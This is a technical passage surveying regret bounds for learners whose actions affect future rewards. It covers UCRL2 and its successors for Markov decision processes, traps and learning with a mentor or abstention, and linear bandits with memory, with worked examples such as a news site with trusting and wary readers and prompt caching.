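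The news site with trusting and wary readers doesn't fit any of these forms, because a sensational headline lowers the next reward of the plain headline as well as its own. A rotting method that follows the latest rewards settles on sensational headlines there, just as a sliding-window method does. The rotting method keeps a separate record for each headline and doesn't track the readers' trust, which affects the rewards of both.

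## What does modelling the problem as a Markov decision process add?

A learner that treats the news site as a Markov decision process (MDP) can weigh a sensational headline's extra clicks against the lower rewards that follow. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm, UCRL2, that learns to plan this way. Its regret against the best policy, not just the best fixed arm, grows as √T, up to a logarithmic factor. However, the regret bound also grows with the number of states, and it holds only if the learner can get from any state to any other.

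### From history to state

If the environment follows a fixed rule with a memory of m rounds, and the state is the list of the learner's last m actions, the average reward for each combination of state and action stays the same. The learner can estimate it by averaging the rewards it observes, as UCB does for each arm. The model represents the environment's reactions to the learner's actions as moves from one state to another.

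Seeing the state is not enough to choose well. At the news site, a learner that ran a separate copy of UCB for each state would still settle on the sensational headline, because it pays more immediately in both. To plan, the learner must also know what each state is worth. Let r(s,a) be the average reward for action a in state s, and let ρ* be the highest average reward per round that any policy can sustain. The values of the states, h(s), satisfy

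ρ* + h(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + average of h(next state)].

Only the differences between these values matter. At the news site, ρ* is 0.6 and the trusting state is worth 0.5 more than the wary one. Showing trusting readers a sensational headline gains 0.2 immediately but loses 0.5 by making them wary, so the plain headline is better by 0.3.

Regret in an MDP is Tρ* minus the learner's total reward. Jaksch and colleagues note that even an algorithm that knew the whole MDP could expect to beat Tρ* by at most order D, the diameter, which doesn't grow with T. Regret against ρ* is therefore the same as complete policy regret, apart from that constant. The table compares the two benchmarks in four earlier examples.

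| Problem | State | Best fixed arm, per round | Best policy, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site | Readers' trust | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copying opponent | Learner's last move | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two jokes that go stale | Last joke told | 0.2 | 1 |
| Steady arm and recovering arm | Rounds since the recovering arm's last play | 0.5 | 0.67 |

### How UCRL2 learns

UCRL2 applies the idea behind UCB's bonus to whole models of the environment. For each state and action, it records the average reward and how often each next state followed. It considers every MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within a margin of error of these estimates, picks the one with the highest ρ*, and follows the best policy for it. It keeps that policy until the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, then recalculates.

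Infinitely many MDPs are plausible, but Jaksch and colleagues turn the search into one planning problem by treating the choice of a model as part of each action. With wary readers, for example, the learner plans as if it could choose both the headline and, within the margin of error, how readers will react to it. Value iteration, a standard planning method, then finds the policy and the most favorable model together.

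If that model is accurate, its policy earns about ρ*. If the model is too optimistic, its policy leads the learner to states and actions it has little data on, and the new observations correct the model.

With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret over T rounds is at most

34 × D × S × √(A T ln(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The learner doesn't need to know D.

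The factors come from errors in the estimated transition probabilities. After n uses of an action in a state, the estimated probabilities of the S possible next states have a total error of about √(S/n). Being wrong about the next state reduces the total reward by at most about D, because the learner can travel from one state to the other in D rounds on average and loses at most 1 in each. So the n-th use adds about D√(S/n) to the regret. If the learner divides its T rounds equally among the SA combinations of state and action, the total regret is of order DS√(AT).

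Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some MDP, provided that S, A, D and T are large enough. Their construction has poor states with reward 0 and rich states with reward 1. Nearly every action in a poor state leads to a rich state with probability 4/D, but one action in one poor state has a slightly higher probability of doing so. The learner has to find that action among many, and the transitions that could reveal it are rare when D is large.

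Planning with UCRL2 gives a better guarantee than mini-batched Exp3 only when a policy can do much better than any fixed arm. For two states, two actions, a diameter of 1 and a million rounds, UCRL2's regret bound with δ = 0.05 is about 394,000. In the problem with two jokes, this guarantees a reward of about 606,000, while telling one joke throughout earns 200,000. Mini-batched Exp3 guarantees only about 157,000, because its bound of 42,700 is relative to the best fixed joke. At the news site, always running plain headlines is the best policy, so mini-batched Exp3 has the better guarantee, with a bound about nine times smaller than UCRL2's.

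### The price of a long memory

With ten arms and a memory of three rounds, there are 1,000 states, and the learner can reach any of them in at most three rounds. Over a million rounds, DS√(AT) is about 9.5 million, but regret cannot exceed one million. With its constant and logarithmic factor included, UCRL2's bound falls below T only after about 3.3 trillion rounds.

Part of this regret comes from learning how states follow one another, which the designer already knows. When the state is a list of past actions, the next state is certain, because the learner's new action joins the list and the oldest one drops out. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a bound of order √(DΓSAT) for a version called UCRL2B, where Γ is the largest number of next states that can follow one action in one state. Here Γ is 1, so the leading term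 falls to about 173,000.

The best rates now use the span of h, the difference in value between the most and least valuable states, instead of the diameter. The span is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first efficient algorithm with regret of order √(span × SAT) that doesn't need to know the span in advance. Its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the leading terms, without constants or logarithms, for 1,000 states, ten actions, a diameter of 3, a span of 1 and a million rounds.

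| Result | Order of regret | Leading term in the example |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | 9,500,000 |
| UCRL2B | √(DΓSAT) | 173,000 |
| Boone and Zhang | √(span × SAT) | 100,000 |

The last row is misleading for a game of this length. Boone and Zhang's bound has a second term that grows more slowly with T but much faster with the number of states, and in this example that term is about 500 billion. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) calculate how long a game must be before each algorithm reaches the best rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this example would need 10^140 rounds with Boone and Zhang's algorithm and about ten billion with Zamir, Zurek and Chen's.

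Zamir and colleagues also prove that the part of the regret that doesn't grow with T must increase with the square of the span if the algorithm doesn't know the span, but can be kept proportional to the span if it does.

If transitions are deterministic and rewards have no noise, their algorithm's regret hardly grows with T. If the algorithm is also given the span, its regret in the example is of order 10,000, the number of state-action pairs whose rewards it has to learn. But clicks are noisy, and with noise the regret again grows as √T, as in an ordinary stochastic bandit.

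Environments that reset are easier still. For N separate episodes, each with a total reward of at most 1, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) gives a regret bound of order √(SAN) + S⁸A³, however many rounds an episode lasts. The first term matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a state but its actions don't affect the next one. The second term doesn't grow with N, so planning within an episode adds almost nothing to the regret in the long run, but with 1,000 states and ten actions that term is 10^27.

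The number of possible lists of past actions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so using the list as the state is practical only if it is short and there are few actions. Tallying bandits and linear bandits with memory avoid this growth by assuming that many different histories have related rewards.

### When the learner cannot see the state

The news site records clicks but can't observe trust directly. If trust depends only on the last headline, the site can use that headline as the state without losing information. If trust also depends on the last month of headlines, the same state will include both trusting and wary readers, and the average rewards and transitions that UCRL2 estimates will depend on the headlines the algorithm chose earlier.

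A designer may have several candidates for the state, such as the last headline, the last three headlines or last week's clicks. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) studies a learner that must find the right one while earning rewards. Its analysis relies on UCRL2's guarantee that, if the state is right, the average reward over τ rounds is within 34DS√(A ln(τ/δ)/τ) of ρ*, with high probability. A long enough trial of the right state therefore gives a good estimate of what the learner can earn with it. If a candidate's average reward later falls too far below its earlier estimate, that is evidence that the candidate is wrong.

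State can also be part of the benchmark. *Chasing Ghosts* (Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz, 2014) compares a learner with policies whose internal state changes with the rewards they receive. The rewards are oblivious, so the learner's actions don't affect them.

Their example is a driver with three routes to work. A policy sets tomorrow's route based only on today's satisfaction, a number between 0 and 1. The driver takes route 1 if satisfaction is between 1/3 and 2/3, route 2 if it is below 1/6 or above 5/6, and route 3 otherwise. The policy works very well if the driver starts with the right route, but the driver doesn't know which one that is. The driver therefore has three policies to compete with, which differ only in their first route.

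A driver who could see every route's satisfaction each day could work out where all three policies would be and achieve regret of order √T. A driver who sees only one route's satisfaction loses track of a policy as soon as the driver and the policy take different routes, because the policy's next move depends on a reward the driver didn't see. Even if one policy earns 1 every day and the others earn 0, the driver may never find out which one earns 1.

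Feige and colleagues reduce the problem to a bandit with two arms in which the learner doesn't know which arm it is playing. The good arm stands for following the best policy in its correct state, and the other for doing anything else. The learner can stay on its current arm or try to switch, but a switch to the good arm succeeds only with small probability. If the good arm always gave the same reward, the learner could learn that reward by exploring and then try to switch whenever it received less. A lemma about local repetition extends this idea to arbitrary reward sequences.

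For a fixed number of policies and internal states, the resulting regret is of order T ln ln T / (ln T)^(1/4). No algorithm can guarantee regret below order T / (ln T)^(3/2), even in the driver's problem. Both rates are only slightly sublinear. With regret of order √T, halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds. At the rate in the lower bound, a learner that has played a million rounds needs about three billion in total to halve its average regret. At the rate in the upper bound, it needs 10^96, even without the ln ln T factor.

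A learner in an MDP with visible states doesn't have this problem. A policy's next action depends only on the environment's current state, so the learner can start following any policy at any time.

### Traps and recovery

A finite diameter rules out traps, states that the learner can enter but never leave. The environment that punishes one first move forever has an infinite diameter, because no sequence of actions leads out of the punished state. Jaksch and colleagues argue that some such condition seems necessary. A learner that explores may end up in a bad part of the MDP, and it then needs up to D rounds on average to get back. If readers who cancel a subscription take at least 10,000 rounds to return, D is at least 10,000 and the bound grows accordingly.

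The diameter can be infinite even without a trap, because some states may be impossible to reach. Suppose the site's model includes a third kind of reader, the devoted fan, but no headline ever creates one. UCRL2 assigns devoted fans the highest possible reward and gives every headline a tiny chance of producing them. Jaksch and colleagues explain that this prevents it from finding the best policy. Algorithms that use the span can handle such states.

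Even without traps, a learner that doesn't know which states it can reach has to keep looking for rewards that may not exist. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the learner can earn 1/2 per round or try an action that may lead, with probability ε, to a state where it can earn 1 per round. If ε is 0, it should settle for 1/2, but no number of failed attempts can rule out a very small positive ε. A learner that does well whether or not ε is 0 must therefore keep trying, so it can't have logarithmic regret when ε is 0. This adds much less regret than a trap does, because regret of order √T is still possible.

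Weakening the benchmark is one way to get guarantees without any condition on the states. In the γ-regret that Zamir and colleagues discuss, each round's benchmark is the most that any policy could earn from the learner's current state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per round. This counts the future effects of each action but not the opportunities the learner has already lost. In the environment that punishes one first move forever, a learner that makes this move has a γ-regret of 0, because no policy could earn anything afterwards. As with external regret, the learner's own mistakes can lower the benchmark.

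If the learner can recover, γ-regret is useful. Zamir and colleagues show that low γ-regret implies low regret against ρ* when γ = 1 − 1/T.

Results for more general environments define recovery in terms of rewards instead of states. De Farias and Megiddo, in *Combining Expert Advice in Reactive Environments* (2006), consider a learner that chooses among experts, which are ready-made strategies, and follows one at a time for longer and longer stretches. The learner's average reward approaches the best expert's if following an expert for long enough earns about the same average whatever the learner did before. This condition doesn't require individual states to be reachable, but it does rule out bad advice that permanently lowers what a good expert can earn.

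Ryabko and Hutter, in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), let rewards depend on the whole history in any way. They assume the environment belongs to a known, countable class. After any history, some policy must be able to get back to nearly the best long-run average, and the reward lost on the way must grow more slowly than the length of that history. Suppose after k sensational headlines, readers need √k plain ones before they trust the site again. The diameter is infinite because recovery can take arbitrarily long, but their condition allows this. In return, they prove only that the average reward converges to the best possible level, with no rate.

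### Asking for help and abstaining

When traps exist, the learner needs information that it can't get by trying every action. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions, one extremely good and the other extremely bad, where a learner that knows nothing else can only guess which is which.

An advisor can supply the missing information. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner has a finite list of N hypotheses about the environment and may let the advisor act in its place. The advisor must never take an action that permanently lowers the average reward the learner can achieve, and must take a best action with probability greater than ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, the advisor may choose badly nearly 90% of the time, as long as its mistakes are reversible.

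The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans with it for a while. The advisor takes no ruinous actions, so the learner takes a planned action itself only if it is confident that the advisor might have taken it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor, whose choice gives it evidence about which hypothesis is right. The learner can thus end up performing much better than the advisor.

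One version of the bound limits the average loss per round, over an effective length of T rounds, to order

(N⁶ ln N × τ / (εT))^(1/4),

where τ is at least 1 and is larger for environments that take a long time to settle down. Total regret is therefore of order T^(3/4), measured against the best policy, even though the environment contains traps. The dependence on N is severe. With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1, τ = 1 and a leading constant of 1, the bound says nothing until T exceeds about 23 million.

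Plaut and co-authors replace the list of hypotheses with an assumption that the learner can transfer knowledge between similar situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these chances. In general, it must either ask a mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help go to zero. *Safe Learning under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to MDPs with traps and achieves sublinear regret with a sublinear number of questions. Regret in this work is relative to the mentor's performance, so the guarantee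 is weak if the mentor performs poorly.

Both approaches need an advisor. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that has no advisor but can always abstain, for a reward of 0. In each round, the learner sees an input described by n numbers and either abstains or uses an existing policy. That policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, so rewards aren't limited to [0,1]. The policy works on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs.

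Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. If very unusual inputs are common enough for the average distance from familiar ones to be infinite, a learner that always acts in round 1 can have infinite expected regret. Most bandit algorithms fail here because they begin by trying every arm. But caution alone isn't enough. If every input is at distance T from the familiar ones, a single mistake can reduce the reward by about LT, while always abstaining may forgo a reward of T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

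Their algorithm always abstains on inputs at a distance of more than about ln T. It divides the region closer in into small cubes and uses the policy in each cube until the data show that the reward there is negative. Its regret is of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability of an input beyond ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The second term comes from abstaining on distant inputs that may have been safe. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the total is sublinear. With n = 1, the power of T is 2/3, but even if L + σ² and the hidden constant are both 1, the first term exceeds T at a million rounds. With n = 10, the power is already 11/12.

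This guarantee covers bad actions that lower the reward once, not traps. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so a bad action has no effect on later inputs or rewards. Liaw and Plaut point out that any particular loss stops mattering once T is large enough, whereas the loss from a trap keeps growing with T. Before it starts, the learner also has to know L, σ and how to recognize a familiar input.

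### Adversarial rewards and opponents in an MDP

UCRL2 needs the environment to follow the same rule throughout. If the rule changes a known number of times, restarting the algorithm on a suitable schedule gives a regret bound of

65 × ℓ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × DS√(A ln(T/δ)),

where ℓ is the number of periods with a constant rule and D is the largest diameter in any of them. The rate of T^(2/3) thus returns even with a single change.

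When only the rewards change, and they change independently of the learner, √T regret is possible again. Jaksch and colleagues report that Even-Dar and co-authors proved this for known transitions, measuring regret against the best fixed policy. Yu and co-authors then showed that rewards chosen in response to the learner's history can force linear regret.

A small example shows why MDPs are harder than bandits when rewards depend on the learner's actions. Suppose there are two places, and in each round the learner chooses whether to stay or move to the other place for the next round. The opponent always puts a reward of 1 in the place where the learner is not and 0 where it is, so the learner earns nothing. But one of the places has had a reward of 1 in at least half the rounds, and a policy of staying there would have earned about T/2 on the same rewards, so external regret is linear in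 T. In a bandit, Exp3 prevents this by drawing its arm at random after the opponent has set the rewards. Randomizing doesn't help in this MDP because the opponent sees where the learner is before setting the rewards.

Resets restore the guarantee if the opponent has to set the rewards before each episode begins. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) allows these rewards to depend on everything that happened in earlier episodes. Over T episodes of H rounds each, with S states and A actions, its algorithm has a worst-case regret of order H²S√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The regret is smaller if the rewards change little, and it grows only as a power of ln T if they are drawn independently from one distribution. Some regret remains even if the rewards never change, because the learner still has to estimate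 the transitions.

The benchmark in this result is the best fixed policy on the rewards that actually occurred. Suppose each episode is one reader's visit to the news site. The state can track how the reader's trust changes during the visit, so the benchmark includes those reactions. But if readers return next week and remember how the site treated them, the benchmark doesn't account for how a different policy would have changed their later visits. External regret and policy regret therefore still differ across visits, even when each visit is modelled as an MDP.

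In a Markov game, an opponent's actions also affect the rewards and the transitions. As in a bandit, an opponent with unlimited memory can force linear policy regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora, in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that efficient learning with low policy regret is also impossible if the opponent changes its response rule over time. Even if the opponent follows a fixed rule with a short memory, such learning can be impossible when the learner has exponentially many policies. With 20 states and two actions, for example, the learner has about a million policies that pick one action per state, and the opponent may cooperate with only one of them.

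In an ordinary MDP, a large number of policies does little harm. The transitions are the same whichever policy the learner follows, so it can learn about other policies from what it observes under one. If the opponent responds to the policy as a whole, the learner can lose this advantage and may have to try the policies one by one. Mini-batching still works if the learner treats each policy as an arm, but the guarantee can be very weak. If there are a million policies, the opponent remembers one episode, and the total reward per episode is between 0 and 1, the regret bound falls below T, the largest possible regret over T episodes, only after about 800 million episodes.

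Nguyen-Tang and Arora recover a rate of √T by assuming that the opponent has a short memory, follows a fixed rule, and is consistent, meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies. The learner can then use the responses it sees under one policy to predict the response to another. Consistency rules out an opponent that cooperates until the learner crosses an exact threshold, such as a reader who tolerates one sensational headline in ten but leaves at the second.

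## Can the structure of a bandit and the planning of an MDP be combined?

A learner can plan around the effects of its own actions without studying every history separately if the same few unknown numbers determine the rewards after every history. *Linear Bandits with Memory* (Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023) introduced a model of this kind. It compares the learner with the best sequence of actions, so its regret is complete policy regret. The best known bound for this model has since improved from order T^(3/4) to order √T, and memory increases the bound only slightly.

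### Many histories, few unknowns

In an ordinary linear bandit, each action is a list of d numbers, its features, and the learner has to find another list of d numbers, θ. The average reward is their inner product, which multiplies each feature by the matching entry of θ and adds up the results. A music service might describe songs by how much rock and pop they contain. The entries of θ are then a listener's taste for each. A linear bandit with memory adds a matrix A that depends on the last m actions:

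average reward in round t = ⟨a(t), A(a(t−m), …, a(t−1)) θ⟩.

The learner knows the rule for A but not θ. Clerici and colleagues use

A = (I + sum of a aᵀ over the last m actions)^γ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves θ unchanged. If γ is negative, recent actions lower the rewards of similar ones, as when a listener tires of a genre. If it is positive, they raise them. If the arms have no features in common, an arm with n plays in the last m rounds has its usual reward multiplied by (1 + n)^γ, so each arm has its own reward process. If they share features, playing one arm also changes the rewards of others.

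Suppose θ is (0.8, 0.6), m is 1 and γ is −1. A rock song has features (1, 0), a pop song (0, 1) and a pop-rock song (0.71, 0.71). The table gives the average reward for each song after each possible previous song.

| Previous song | Rock | Pop | Pop-rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rock | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Pop | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Pop-rock | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Knowing θ is not enough to choose well. A greedy learner starts with pop-rock, which still has the highest immediate reward after that, so the learner plays it forever and earns 0.49 per round. Alternating between rock and pop earns 0.7 per round.

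*Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (Ann, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that greedy play can also fail when γ is positive. In a version of the paper's example where the initial matrix is not the identity, one action gives a reward of 0.1 at first and 0.2 when repeated, while the other gives nothing at first and 0.99 when repeated. A greedy learner never plays the second action, so it earns 0.2 per round.

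Learning θ is easy. If a second rock song in a row earns 0.4, and the service knows that the repetition halved the reward, it can work out that a rock song earns 0.8 when the listener is fresh. With 100 songs and a memory of ten, UCRL2 would treat each of the 10^20 histories as a separate state, but θ still has only two entries.

### Repeating a good block

Clerici and colleagues use a cyclic approximation to avoid planning over the whole game. They look for a good block of m + L actions and repeat it. The first m actions replace whatever was in memory, so the last L rewards depend only on actions inside the block.

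Repeating a block loses little reward if L is much larger than m. Rewards in this model can be negative, so let B be the largest possible absolute value of a reward. Some stretch of L rounds in the best sequence earns at least the sequence's average reward per round. A block can copy that stretch together with the m actions before it. Each repetition then earns at least that average over its last L rounds and loses at most 2B in each of the m warm-up rounds. The total loss is therefore at most 2mBT/(m + L). Clerici and colleagues give an example with half this loss, so the bound can be improved by at most a factor of two.

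To find a good block, OFUL-memory adapts OFUL, a standard algorithm for linear bandits. OFUL keeps an ellipsoid of values for θ that fit the data and plays the action with the highest reward under the most favorable of them. Its regret in an ordinary linear bandit is of order d√T. OFUL-memory picks a whole block this way, plays it, and then updates its estimate of θ from the last L rewards.

In the original proof, the regret from not knowing θ was of order dL√T. Longer blocks reduced the loss from warm-ups but increased this term, and the block length that best balanced the two gave a bound of order T^(3/4). For ten features, a memory of 50 rounds and a horizon of a million rounds, the recommended block has 71 rounds, of which 50 are warm-up.

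Ann and colleagues showed that the factor L was an artifact of the original proof. OFUL-memory's ellipsoid reflects only the data from before the current block. The original proof measured uncertainty as if the current block's data had already arrived, and keeping the ellipsoid valid on that scale required enlarging it by a factor that grows with L. Ann and colleagues leave the ellipsoid as it is and account separately for the delay in using new data. This delay adds regret proportional to L rather than L√T. Blocks can then be much longer (2,236 rounds in the example), and the same algorithm has regret of order √(dmT) + d√T when B is 1.

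The paper also introduces GLBM-SCB, an algorithm that gives less weight to uncertainty about actions late in a block. In a linear model, how much information an action provides depends on its features, not on the reward that follows. The algorithm can therefore calculate in advance how much the early actions of a block will reduce uncertainty about the later ones. This lowers the first term to √(mT).

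### Planning over memory states

In *Bellman-Centric Learning*, Liu and Jia (2026) replace fixed blocks with a policy that chooses each action based on the last m actions. These m actions are the state of an MDP whose transitions the learner already knows. Their algorithm, RSM-LinUCB, estimates rewards like a linear bandit algorithm and plans like an MDP algorithm.

For each action a in state s, let φ = Aᵀa be the action's features after the memory has changed them, so that the average reward is ⟨φ, θ⟩. The algorithm keeps an information matrix V, which starts as a multiple of I, and adds φφᵀ to it in every round.

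1. It estimates θ from all the rewards so far by regularized least squares.
2. It gives every action in every state an optimistic reward u(s,a), which is the estimated reward plus a bonus proportional to √(φᵀV⁻¹φ). The bonus is large for combinations of features that the learner has rarely observed. No u may exceed B or fall below −B.
3. It computes J(s), the highest total of optimistic rewards obtainable from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 1 − 1/T per round.
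4. In each round, it plays the action with the highest sum of u(s,a) and the discounted J of the state that follows.
5. It keeps u and J fixed until the determinant of V has doubled, and then returns to the first step.

The determinant measures how much the learner knows about θ as a whole, because the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√det V. With one feature that always equals 1, doubling the determinant means roughly doubling the number of observations. With ten features, B = 1 and a suitable starting matrix, the determinant doubles so rarely that the learner makes at most 133 plans in a million rounds. The actions can still vary under one plan, because a single policy can alternate between rock and pop.

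Frequent changes of plan would reduce the learner's reward because each new plan may start from a memory that suits the old one. Liu and Jia bound this loss by comparing any two states. If the learner plays the same m actions from both, the two memories become identical, so only the first m rewards can differ, by at most 2B each. A learner in the worse state can copy the best plan for the better one, so the two states' values differ by at most 2Bm.

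This bound limits the regret from each plan. While a plan is in force, the optimistic reward in each round equals J of the current state minus the discounted J of the next. When we add up these differences, the values of the intermediate states nearly cancel, and what remains is the rate that the plan can sustain, with an error of at most 2Bm. Because the rewards are optimistic, that rate is at least as high as the true best rate. With N plans in total,

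regret ≤ 2(N + 2)Bm + total of (optimistic reward − true average reward).

The second term is the same kind of sum as in an ordinary linear bandit. Keeping the estimates fixed widens the confidence intervals by a factor of at most √2, so this term is still of order σd√T + dB, where σ measures the noise. Since N is of order d ln T, the total regret is of order dB(m + 1) + σd√T, up to logarithmic factors.

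Memory therefore adds regret that hardly grows with T. Unlike UCRL2, the learner doesn't have to estimate the transitions, so memory adds regret only when the learner changes its plan. The next table compares the results for B = 1, σ = 1, ten features, a memory of 50 and a million rounds. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Result | Order of regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| OFUL-memory, Clerici and colleagues | √(d(m+1)) × T^(3/4) | 714,000 |
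| OFUL-memory, Ann and colleagues | √(dmT) + d√T | 32,400 |
| GLBM-SCB, Ann and colleagues | √(mT) + d√T | 17,100 |
| RSM-LinUCB, Liu and Jia | d(m+1) + d√T | 10,500 |

Including constants and logarithms, Liu and Jia's bound is about 521,000 in this example, which is still a weak guarantee. Less than 4% of it comes from memory, and nearly all the rest comes from noise.

Liu and Jia also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order by more than logarithmic factors. In their example for the memory term, one of d directions gives a reward of B per round, but only after the learner has chosen it m times in a row. The learner has to try the directions one after another, and on average loses at least (d − 1)Bm/2 in reward, or 225 with the numbers above. The noise term is the known lower bound for ordinary linear bandits.

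The T^(2/3) lower bound for environments with memory doesn't apply here, because θ stays fixed and the rewards don't drift.

These guarantees assume that a solver does the planning. Ten actions and a memory of 50 give 10^50 states, and the general planning method that Liu and Jia analyze may need about 28 million rounds of improvement, each covering every state, to compute one plan. OFUL-memory and GLBM-SCB instead search for the best block of actions, and their proofs assume that they find it exactly. Clerici and colleagues use gradient ascent in practice, but they show that even a block of two actions with one feature can produce a problem that is neither convex nor concave, so the search may stop at a poor solution.

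### Clicks and other curved rewards

A click probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can't be a linear function of θ everywhere. Generalized linear bandits pass the inner product through a known increasing curve, such as the S-shaped logistic function. Where the curve is nearly flat, a large change in θ barely affects the click rate, so clicks provide little information about θ. The parameter κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope. For the logistic function, if click probabilities range from 1% to 99%, κ is about 101.

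GLBM-SCB has a regret bound for such rewards of order

√(mT) + d√T + √κ × d²(mT)^(1/4) + κd².

The curvature κ doesn't appear in the terms that grow as √T, but these terms dominate only in very long games. With the numbers from the table and κ = 101, the √T terms add up to about 17,100, while the third term is about 84,500.

The algorithm also starts by repeating an exploratory block until it has enough information about every direction. Liu and Jia point out that this phase may never end if the available actions don't cover the features well, and regret can then be linear. Their version, RSM-GLMUCB, has no such phase. Its κ term is about 10,000 in the example and doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. Liu and Jia leave open whether that term is necessary.

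### Simulations and caches

Clerici and colleagues tested their method on a problem with three features, a memory of two and γ = −3. It earned more reward than both ordinary OFUL and a greedy learner that was given θ, because it delayed good actions until their rewards had recovered. In a problem with positive γ where greedy play fails, ordinary OFUL also did well, because the best plan was to repeat one action and OFUL's exploration was enough to find it.

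Liu and Jia ran their algorithm, RSM-LinUCB, for a million rounds on a problem with ten actions, each of which gave a reward only after the learner had repeated it m times, with m ranging from 100 to 1,000. It had at least 61% less regret than each of the four algorithms they compared it with, including both kinds of block algorithm. An algorithm that rarely changes its plan has an advantage in this test, since every switch means m rounds without reward. In a second test, where repetition gradually raised rewards, RSM-LinUCB had about 53% less regret than the best competitor. The best sequence in both tests is a single action repeated throughout, so neither test measures how well the algorithm finds plans that alternate between actions.

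Their caching experiments do require such plans. A server that runs a language model can store its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. In each ten-second round, a controller refreshes one of 855 beginnings, which then remains available for another 180 rounds, or half an hour. The reward measures how much stored text the server can reuse, averaged over 36 requests. Refreshing a beginning already in the cache only keeps it there longer, so a good controller cycles through different ones.

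Liu and Jia simulated 100,000 rounds using requests from a recorded set of 12,031. RSM-LinUCB had at least 20% less regret than the other algorithms. In a second task, the cache stored complete answers and reused them for questions with the same meaning. RSM-GLMUCB had at least 46% less regret than GLBM-SCB and an algorithm that ignored memory. Each result averages only three runs, and the simulated demand never changed, whereas requests to a real server may shift over the day.

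The planning was feasible because the caches have a simple structure. For the stored answers, for example, the controller only has to sort the items by estimated value and keep the best. Even so, Liu and Jia approximated the optimistic rewards in both tasks, which adds a factor of about √d to the part of the regret bound that comes from noise.

### Memory that fades but never ends

A fixed memory length is unrealistic if an action's influence declines gradually. Hwang and colleagues model the influence with a hidden state x, a list of numbers such as a user's current interests. In each round,

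next state = Fx + Ga + noise,
reward = ⟨a, Hx⟩ + noise,

where a is the action and F, G and H are matrices that the learner doesn't know. The reward is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the action for a given state and linear in the state for a given action. Since the state depends on earlier actions, the reward depends on products of the current action with past ones.

The best plan may require varying the action. Suppose the state x is a single number, the action a is −1 or 1, the next state is 0.5x + a, and the reward is −0.5ax. Repeating one action pushes the state toward 2 or −2, where the learner loses 1 per round. Alternating between the two actions earns about 0.33 per round in the long run.

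Hwang and colleagues assume the dynamics are stable, so an action's influence after h rounds is at most a constant times ρ^h, for some ρ below 1. If the learner ignores everything more than m rounds old, the error in each predicted reward is at most of order ρ^m. They choose m so that ρ^m = 1/√T, which limits the total error over T rounds to order √T. For a million rounds, m is about 6 when ρ is 0.3 and 135 when ρ is 0.95.

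With this cutoff, the problem resembles a linear bandit with memory, and repeating a good block is again nearly as good as the best sequence. The learner needs only the matrices HG, HFG, HF²G and so on, which give the effect of an action 1, 2, 3 and more rounds later, and doesn't have to identify F, G and H separately. If actions have p features, these matrices contain p²m unknown numbers, and the average reward is approximately linear in them. The algorithm, Block-OFUL, estimates these numbers and picks each block optimistically.

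Random changes in the state also persist, which complicates the analysis. A chance rise in a listener's interest can raise the rewards in one block, influence which block the learner picks next, and still affect the rewards in that next block. The usual confidence bounds don't apply when the noise in a reward is related to the learner's choice in this way. Hwang and colleagues again use stability to handle this. The old noise fades during the warm-up, and they bound what is left of it in all rounds at once, whichever blocks the learner picks.

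The resulting regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The previous algorithm for this model reportedly had a rate of T^(2/3), because it explored at random for a fixed period and then committed to one plan. In general, exploring for n rounds leaves errors of about 1/√n, so committing adds about T/√n to the regret, on top of about n from exploration. The total is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Block-OFUL avoids this trade-off by continuing to learn while it collects rewards.

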